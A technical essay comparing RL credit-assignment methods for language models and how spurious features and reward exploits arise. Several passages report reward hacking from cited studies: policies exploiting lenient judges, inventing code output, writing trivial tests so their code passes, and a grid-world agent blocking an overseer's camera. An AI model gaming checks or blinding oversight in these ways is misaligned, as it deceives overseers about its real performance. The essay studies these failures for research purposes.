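In 2024, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* trained 13-billion-parameter models with each method on the same labels, using up to 60,908 pairs from each of five datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average. It was 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. PPO got slightly more from the same number of labels, but it also needed a reward model, a critic and fresh responses. The choice of labels mattered far more than the algorithm. DPO scored 58.0 with 9,270 pairs from the HelpSteer dataset and 58.1 with 158,530 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data.

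The same paper summarizes another comparison from that year, by Xu and colleagues, in which DPO did poorly when the training responses were unlike what the starting model would write. PPO did better, and so did a version of DPO that periodically collected new responses. This suggests that sampling mattered more than how credit was assigned.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested sampling directly by varying how often DPO's responses came from an updated model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model separately on math problems scored by a verifier and on user requests scored by a reward model. The last two columns give scores judged by GPT-4o, with the AlpacaEval scores corrected for length.

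| Method | MATH-500 (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO, fixed responses | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, model updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, model updated every step | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Fresh responses account for most of the difference. On math, updating the model only every 100 steps scored 58.9%, which was as good as updating it every step. Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well, although DPO trained on only two of the responses it sampled for each prompt. Using every pair of right and wrong responses did not substantially improve results, so the discarded responses seem to have contained little useful information beyond what was in the chosen pair.

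Both methods in this comparison use one weight for a whole response, so the comparison doesn't show whether a critic would have helped. Comparing PPO with REINFORCE is a better test, and there, whether the critic helped depended heavily on how well it worked.

Generating new responses during training doesn't always help. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, DPO with fixed responses improved by about 0.6 over its baseline and stayed there, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline. *CroCo* attributes this to the external reward model, whose flaws the policy can exploit as it changes. That can't be the whole explanation, because Lanchantin and colleagues also used an external reward model for user requests and saw large gains. How reliable the reward model is on the task probably matters more than whether it is external.

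### Long tasks with many turns

Broadcast credit works least well when a model acts as an agent, writing many responses and getting an observation after each. Zhang puts typical lengths at 500 to 30,000 tokens for a reasoning problem and 100,000 to 500,000 for an agent's task, spread over 10 to 100 turns or more. In one software engineering setup, agents averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. With that many turns, one mistaken early tool call can cause dozens of sensible later actions to receive the same penalty as the mistake.

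*Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) examined four such tasks: two puzzles (Sokoban and a small Sudoku), a slippery grid called FrozenLake, and WebShop, a simulated online store. The agents' commands to the environment made up only 2.6 to 15.3% of the text, and the rest was reasoning. The paper's method, ActFocus, multiplies the weight of reasoning tokens by 0.1 and that of action tokens by 1 to 1.5. The multiplier is highest for action tokens where a frozen copy of the model has high "energy", a measure of uncertainty computed from its logits. In Sokoban, where 4% of the tokens were actions, this raises the actions' share of the total weight to about a third.

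The experiments compared ActFocus with ordinary PPO and GRPO on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The table gives the final and peak success rates during training, in percent.

| Task and model size | Algorithm | Ordinary, final | ActFocus, final | Ordinary, peak | ActFocus, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 3B | PPO | 26.2 | 37.5 | 28.7 | 37.5 |
| Sokoban, 3B | GRPO | 0.0 | 23.2 | 17.8 | 23.2 |
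| FrozenLake, 3B | PPO | 16.6 | 27.0 | 24.6 | 27.0 |
| FrozenLake, 3B | GRPO | 12.5 | 6.8 | 26.2 | 19.1 |
| Sudoku, 0.5B | PPO | 16.2 | 81.4 | 16.2 | 82.0 |
| Sudoku, 1.5B | GRPO | 15.8 | 79.5 | 70.9 | 80.9 |
| WebShop, 3B | GRPO | 14.1 | 51.6 | 44.9 | 51.6 |

Much of ActFocus's gain under GRPO came from avoiding a late collapse. On Sudoku, it finished 64 points ahead, but the two methods' best checkpoints were only 10 points apart. The improvement with PPO on the smallest Sudoku model is more convincing, because that model hardly learned at all under ordinary training.

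It is less clear that action tokens deserve the credit. He et al. support the idea with a correlation of 0.54 between the energy of action tokens and how much the reward varied between attempts at the same prompt, compared with about zero for reasoning tokens. The correlation helps identify prompts with uncertain outcomes, but it doesn't show which tokens caused those outcomes. If the reasoning ends with "so I should push the box right", the decision was already made there, so the command that follows is nearly certain and its exact advantage is close to zero.

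A simpler explanation is that ActFocus reduces noise. Its weights depend on a token's position and prefix rather than on which token the policy chose, so they act like a lower learning rate for reasoning. This reduces the noise from updates to hundreds of reasoning tokens, but also slows the learning of useful reasoning. On WebShop, removing the reasoning updates entirely made training collapse, and a weight of 0.3 worked better than 0.1.

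*R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) uses retries to locate where credit belongs. The model attempts a task, reads the feedback and identifies the turn where it went wrong. It then restarts from that turn with written advice, which is removed from the text for training. Because the two attempts are identical before the restart, a mask excludes that prefix from the update, and only the parts that differ receive credit. On three agent benchmarks (ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld) and a set of math tests, the paper reports relative improvements of 5 to 52% over standard reinforcement learning baselines. On a baseline of 50%, that range would mean 2.5 to 26 percentage points.

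The mask is one of several changes in R3L and may do little on its own. If a failed attempt has an advantage of −1 and an equally long retry has +1, the updates to their shared prefix cancel anyway. But R3L also triples the advantage of successful attempts, which would leave the prefix with a net +2, so the mask partly prevents a problem that this amplification would create. The retries also use more information than a verdict provides, since error messages and observations show what went wrong. Half of the sampled attempts are retries, so the total number of attempts matches ordinary training. Restarting midway reduces the amount of text generated, although the written diagnoses add some back.

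When the diagnosis is wrong, masking can leave the real mistake unpenalized. For example, if the mistake came at turn 3 but the model restarts from turn 10, turn 3 receives no penalty from either attempt, even if both fail because of it.

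## Which spurious features are learned, and whether the framing matters

A spurious feature is a property of responses that training reinforces although it does not make them better, such as stock phrases, decorative formatting or double-checks that never find an error. The earlier filler example showed that the plain REINFORCE update doesn't favor such features on average, so broadcast credit usually isn't their cause, though people often blame it.

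### What training reinforces on average

Suppose the policy can either use or omit a phrase after some prefix, and uses it with probability p. The average push on the phrase's logit is

$$p(1-p)\,\big(\bar R_{\text{with}}-\bar R_{\text{without}}\big)$$

where the two averages are the expected rewards if the policy uses or omits the phrase and then finishes the response as usual. If p is 0.1 and the phrase raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.6, the push is 0.009. Sampling works like a randomized experiment at every token. After a given prefix, only chance decides whether the phrase appears, so on average training can't confuse the merits of the phrase with those of the text around it.

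The argument about spurious features follows from this:

1. As shown earlier, broadcast and exact credit give the same average update if the responses come from the current policy and the estimator is unbiased.
2. That update favors a choice only if the choice raises the expected reward, given how the current policy continues.
3. If a useless feature spreads anyway, then either the reward favors it, the estimator is biased, a small sample favored it by chance, or the training data was fixed and the feature merely accompanied the preferred responses.

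Because the policy uses the same parameters for all prompts, an update that raises the reward on one kind of prompt also changes its behavior on others, where the learned habit may be useless. These side effects come from the average update, which is the same under both framings.

### Phrases and formats that the reward pays for

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to the training of its "Nerdy" personality, when the company unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors with creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output. A feedback loop during training also spread the habit to other modes, so the reward alone doesn't explain everywhere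 it appeared.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately rewarded spurious features. They trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a verifier that also accepted any response containing a chosen word. Accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct verifier, 64.3% when the chosen word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python", according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors.

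The two words had different effects because they accompanied different behaviors. "Certainly" left the arithmetic mostly intact, but once every response contained it, every reward was 1 and the model could learn nothing more from the rewards. "Python" led the model to write code that it couldn't run and then invent the output. The damage depended on how often the policy already used the word and how much reward the word brought, the same two factors as in the formula above. The verifier's initial error rate predicted the damage poorly.

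Finer credit would not have prevented this. Exact credit would reinforce "python", the token that secured the reward, with less noise. Because the reward was certain after that token, every later token would have an advantage of zero, and nothing would keep the arithmetic accurate. Egashira and colleagues found similar results with three algorithms, but all three compare whole responses within a group, so the experiments don't test finer credit directly.

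Language model judges can create the same problem without any planted error. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a judge tended to accept responses that began like reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed on math problems, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. Which of the rewarded exploits a policy finds therefore depends partly on chance.

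Errors that the policy can't trigger do much less harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied unit tests that accept some wrong programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, these tests inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on held-out tests, and the wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 steps. Random errors don't favor any feature either. With the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. But a Llama model collapsed with 30% flipped, so tolerance for noise varies between models.

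A reward can also remove a formatting habit. When Egashira and colleagues made the verifier reject correct answers that used a common marker for displayed equations, the policy stopped using the marker and then learned almost as well as usual.

### Features that accompany preferred responses

A fixed preference dataset doesn't provide the randomized experiment that sampling does. Suppose people prefer detailed answers, and detailed answers contain more bullet points, so that bullets appear in 60% of preferred responses and 30% of rejected ones. At the start of DPO training every pair has the same weight, so bullets receive a net push of 0.3 times that weight per pair, even though nobody preferred answers for their bullets. Pairs that differ only in their bullets would correct this, but a dataset may contain few of them.

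PPO and REINFORCE sample new responses, some with bullets and little detail, so in principle they can separate the effect of bullets from the effect of detail. But the reward model learned from the same preference pairs and may reward bullets too, in which case sampling only reveals what the reward model has learned. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes formatting and an authoritative tone as features that optimization exploits because they reliably won approval, and it includes DPO among the methods with this weakness. The length bias in preference data followed the same pattern.

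Dividing credit more finely doesn't solve the problem unless the token weights contain new information about what people wanted. If the weights come from a model trained on the same pairs, they may also be high for bullets.

### A lucky guess after bad reasoning

A verifier that checks only the final answer can't distinguish a guess from a derivation, and exact credit doesn't add that information. On a question with four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so the token for the right letter has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong letter has −0.25. Any useless reasoning before the guess has an advantage of zero. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* notes that credit for the final output also reaches the reasoning before it.

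Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, argue that GRPO encourages guessing because it gives rare successes so much weight. If n<sub>+</sub> responses in a group are right and n<sub>−</sub> are wrong, their advantages are

$$A^+=\sqrt{\frac{n_-}{n_+}},\qquad A^-=-\sqrt{\frac{n_+}{n_-}}$$

A lone success among 16 responses gets an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for each success in an evenly split group. If that success was a guess, the update strongly reinforces it.

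Within a single problem, though, the large weight can't make training favor guessing if guesses make up a larger share of the wrong responses than of the right ones. The positive and negative advantages in a group cancel, so the guesses' total credit is negative on average. The weights matter when training combines different problems. Suppose the policy almost always reasons, and succeeds 50% of the time on half of its multiple-choice problems and 5% of the time on the other half. A blind guess succeeds 25% of the time on both. The table shows the average advantage of guessing in large groups. It includes SignBalance, the alternative that Wang and colleagues propose, which gives every right response a weight of 1 and every wrong one −n<sub>+</sub>/n<sub>−</sub>.

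| Method | Problems solved 50% of the time | Problems solved 5% of the time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus group mean | −0.25 | +0.20 | −0.03 |
| GRPO | −0.50 | +0.92 | +0.21 |
| SignBalance | −0.50 | +0.21 | −0.14 |

Guessing raises the reward on the hard problems. If the policy can't distinguish these problems from the other kind, GRPO trains it to guess on both, even though this lowers the average reward. The bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation, so it would remain even if every token had its own exact advantage before the division.

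SignBalance doesn't distinguish guesses from reasoning either. Within a group, its advantages are GRPO's multiplied by √(n<sub>+</sub>/n<sub>−</sub>), so it only changes how much each problem counts. In a group of 16 responses, the advantage of a single success drops from 3.87 to 1, and that of a single failure changes from −3.87 to −15.

Wang and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on the MATH dataset. SignBalance averaged 36.6% on eight benchmarks, compared with 34.2% for GRPO. SignBalance was more accurate than GRPO on AQuA, a multiple-choice test (35.4% vs. 29.5%), but less accurate on MATH-500, which has open-ended answers (53.6% vs. 56.6%). The average gain was smaller for a 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 43.8% with SignBalance and 42.8% with GRPO.

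This pattern fits the theory, but the gains are hard to attribute to fewer lucky guesses in training. The paper classifies 56% of the training problems as having a limited set of possible answers, but most of those sets are large. By its estimates, a random guess would be right on only about 1.5% of all the problems. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, scored 34.2%, the same as GRPO.

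The paper applies its argument to search agents too. Two attempts that reach the right answer get the same advantage, even if one made several redundant searches. With a 7-billion-parameter agent, SignBalance averaged 37.8% on six question-answering benchmarks, compared with 36.0% for the earlier method Search-R1. SignBalance still gives redundant and useful searches the same credit, so better credit within an attempt can't explain the improvement. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how much the policy's reasoning improved.

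### Gains from random rewards

Random rewards are a good test for bias in the estimator because no feature of a response can raise them. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and decided each response's reward by a coin flip. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose 21.4 points from 49.4%, compared with a rise of 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers. Rewarding any response that put an answer in a box, right or wrong, added 13.8 points. Llama and OLMo models usually gained little from such rewards or got worse.

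The Qwen model often wrote Python code and invented the code's output, much like the models that collapsed under the "python" reward, but here the behavior was useful. Before training, the model was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. The share of its responses containing code rose from 65% to as much as 95.6% during training on random rewards. The same feature can help one model and harm another. In a separate test, starting every response with a sentence that announced Python raised this model's accuracy by 15.0 points and lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

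Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping amplifies behaviors the policy already has, because it stops reinforcing rare tokens sooner than common ones. They tested this by removing clipping in three ways, two of which used each batch for a single update, keeping every probability ratio at 1. Code use and accuracy rose with clipping but not in the main 650-step runs without it. Other runs without clipping improved or got worse by chance.

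This fits both the argument's prediction and Oertell and colleagues' results with random rewards. The random rewards amplified an existing habit with clipping and had no consistent effect without it. Shao and colleagues first left the exact mechanism to future work, but the February 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* presents clipping bias as the explanation.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping itself provides a useful learning signal. They derive an upper bound on the bias that clipping introduces and conclude that this bias is too small to improve performance directly. In their account, clipping makes the policy more deterministic, which doesn't by itself make it more accurate. They also find gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, so an oddity of Qwen's math models can't explain every case.

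The two accounts differ less than they appear to. A more deterministic policy repeats its most common behaviors more often, so its accuracy should rise if those behaviors tend to produce correct answers. Even if the bias in each update is bounded, small biases in the same direction could add up over hundreds of updates.

Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems during pretraining. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Most of the benefit from spurious rewards also disappeared on AIME 2025, a contest held after the model's training data ended. Contamination could explain why the model's existing habits produced so many right answers on MATH-500, while clipping explains why training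 strengthened those habits. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with spurious rewards as a control.

The runs without clipping also show one way the framing can matter even if the estimator is unbiased. Under broadcast credit, chance pushes each habit up or down, as it does with filler. These pushes shrink as a habit approaches 0% or 100% of responses, because the policy rarely samples the alternative, so a habit that drifts to an extreme tends to stay there. Exact credit would prevent this drift, because every token's advantage is zero when the reward is random.

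### Several rewards sharing one advantage

Many training runs combine several rewards. A model that turns questions into database queries, for example, may earn one reward for the required format, another for a query that runs, and a third for a query that returns the right result. Suppose a response has advantages of +0.5 and +0.7 on the first two rewards, but −0.9 on the third because it selected the wrong column. The sum is +0.3, and broadcasting it to every token reinforces the whole response, including the wrong column name. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a real example of this.

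Responses with the wrong column still score lower on average, because the choice of column doesn't affect the format and so doesn't change the format reward. The format reward only adds noise to the column token's credit. If a token affects only one of ten independent rewards with equal variance, the other nine would contribute nine tenths of the variance in its credit. Sharing one advantage should therefore slow learning more as the number of rewards grows.

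Zhai and colleagues' method, MRTPO, gives each reward mainly to the tokens it concerns. For each reward, the policy recomputes its next-token probabilities for the finished response twice, with and without the information the verifier used, such as an error message or the correct query. A token is relevant if this information changes the probabilities at its position. MRTPO spreads half of the reward's advantage evenly and half in proportion to relevance, so a token with ten times the average relevance gets a weight of 5.5 and an irrelevant token gets 0.5. The weights average 1, so the total credit for the response stays almost unchanged.

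The comparison method, GDPO, computes each reward's advantage in the same way as MRTPO but gives every token the sum. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GDPO averaged 71.6% on six database benchmarks and MRTPO averaged 73.2%. Shuffling MRTPO's weights among the tokens of each response lowered its average to 71.0%, so the gain depended on which tokens received the credit. Using one set of weights for all the rewards gave 72.6%.

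Earlier work on token-weighted DPO lacked a control like the shuffled run. This control doesn't quite isolate the effect of credit, because the weights use error messages and correct queries that a plain score doesn't contain. The results fit the idea that broadcasting adds noise. On IFBench, a test of following detailed instructions, MRTPO gained 2.4 and 3.2 points after training with 5 to 13 rewards per prompt. In tool calling, with only two rewards, the final results were close, but MRTPO learned much faster. After ten steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with MRTPO used the required format in 97% of test cases, compared with 2% under GDPO.

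MRTPO also provides the closest evidence on useless double-checks. A check that never changes the answer is filler, so broadcast credit should only make its frequency drift at random. On the database task, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with MRTPO wrote responses 40% shorter than one trained with GDPO, and its average accuracy was 1.3 points higher. Zhai and colleagues explain that MRTPO gives less credit to reasoning that has no effect on the query.

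That explanation is incomplete, because random drift should shorten responses as often as it lengthens them. Either GDPO had some bias toward longer reasoning, perhaps from clipping, or MRTPO's weights introduced a bias toward shorter reasoning. The weights can change the average update because they depend on what happened in each response. The study also has no separate count of double-checks, so some of the missing text may have been something else.

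### Limiting how far credit reaches

Changing how far credit extends across steps can change which exploits a policy learns. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed this with *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". A step here is a whole action, such as writing a set of tests, and may contain many tokens. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with its own reward and all later ones, while MONA credits it only with its own reward, which can include an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later.

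In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. Suppose the judge gives demanding tests and trivial tests the same reward of 0.9, and the model's code passes half of the demanding tests but all of the trivial ones.

| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for code | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
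|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training gives trivial tests an advantage of 0.5, while MONA gives them none. In the experiment, ordinary training did teach models to write overly simple tests. These models earned high rewards, but their code did badly on thorough held-out tests. Models trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code. Both methods used the same supervision, and the researchers ran each with ten random seeds.

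This is consistent with the argument about averages, because MONA avoids the exploit by changing the goal. Cutting off later rewards has the same effect as discounting them to zero, which breaks one of the conditions for the two framings to match. Ordinary training would favor trivial tests whether it gave every token the total reward or its own exact advantage, because trivial tests raise the total.

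More accurate credit for outcomes can bring such exploits back. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based the overseer's approval on what happened when a frozen model completed the task, and the policy again learned a multi-step exploit. VinePPO similarly estimates credit from sampled continuations. Such estimates are useful if the final reward is right, but if it is wrong, the policy learns from them which early steps help to exploit it.

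Limiting credit can prevent an agent from doing its task, as a simple grid world showed. The agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected the block going in. The agent could score twice by blocking the camera with one block. Agents that planned only one step ahead behaved as intended if the overseer's approval was accurate, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. If the approval was noisy, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all.

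MONA also can't teach a good plan whose value the overseer doesn't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which expert Go players at first thought was a mistake. MONA doesn't prevent one-step exploits either, such as code that returns the expected answer for each test. In January 2025, they presented MONA as preparation for models whose plans people can't evaluate, and did not recommend it for the systems of the time.

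### An experiment that changes only the credit

None of these studies compares how often a useless feature spreads under broadcast and exact credit while holding everything else fixed. PURE compared sums with minimums, but this changed the training objective as well as the credit.

| Study | What it changed | Why it doesn't settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues | The reward | Every algorithm compared whole responses |
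| Shao and colleagues | The reward and, separately, clipping | Credit was uniform throughout |
| Wang and colleagues | The advantage formula | It reweights problems, not tokens |
| Zhai and colleagues | Which tokens receive each reward | The token weights use extra information |
| Farquhar and colleagues | How many steps credit reaches | This also changes the goal |

Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic task would suit the missing experiment because its responses are short enough to estimate the value of each prefix accurately by sampling many continuations. Researchers would first train the model to use three phrases, each in about a third of its responses. One would have no effect on the reward, another would earn a reward from a faulty verifier, and the third would make mistakes more likely without making success impossible. A useless double-check could serve as a fourth feature.

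One group of runs would use broadcast advantages and the other accurate token advantages. Both would have the same rewards, per-prompt baseline, learning rate and number of responses, with one update per batch and no division by length or standard deviation. Researchers would compare how often each feature appears at equal reward and at equal KL divergence from the starting model. They would need many runs. If a phrase's final frequency varied between runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 25 runs per group would give each group's average a standard error of 2 points.

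If the argument is right, the rewarded phrase will spread in both groups and the harmful one will decline in both, and these changes will be less noisy under exact credit. The neutral phrase and the useless check should become neither more nor less common on average in either group, but their frequency should vary more between runs under broadcast credit. Researchers could then add clipping, division by length and division by the standard deviation one at a time to see which makes a neutral feature spread. Training a DPO group on fixed pairs in which the neutral phrase appears more often in preferred responses would test the effect of correlations in the data. The argument would be wrong if the neutral phrase became consistently more common under broadcast credit, but not under exact credit, before clipping or either division was added.
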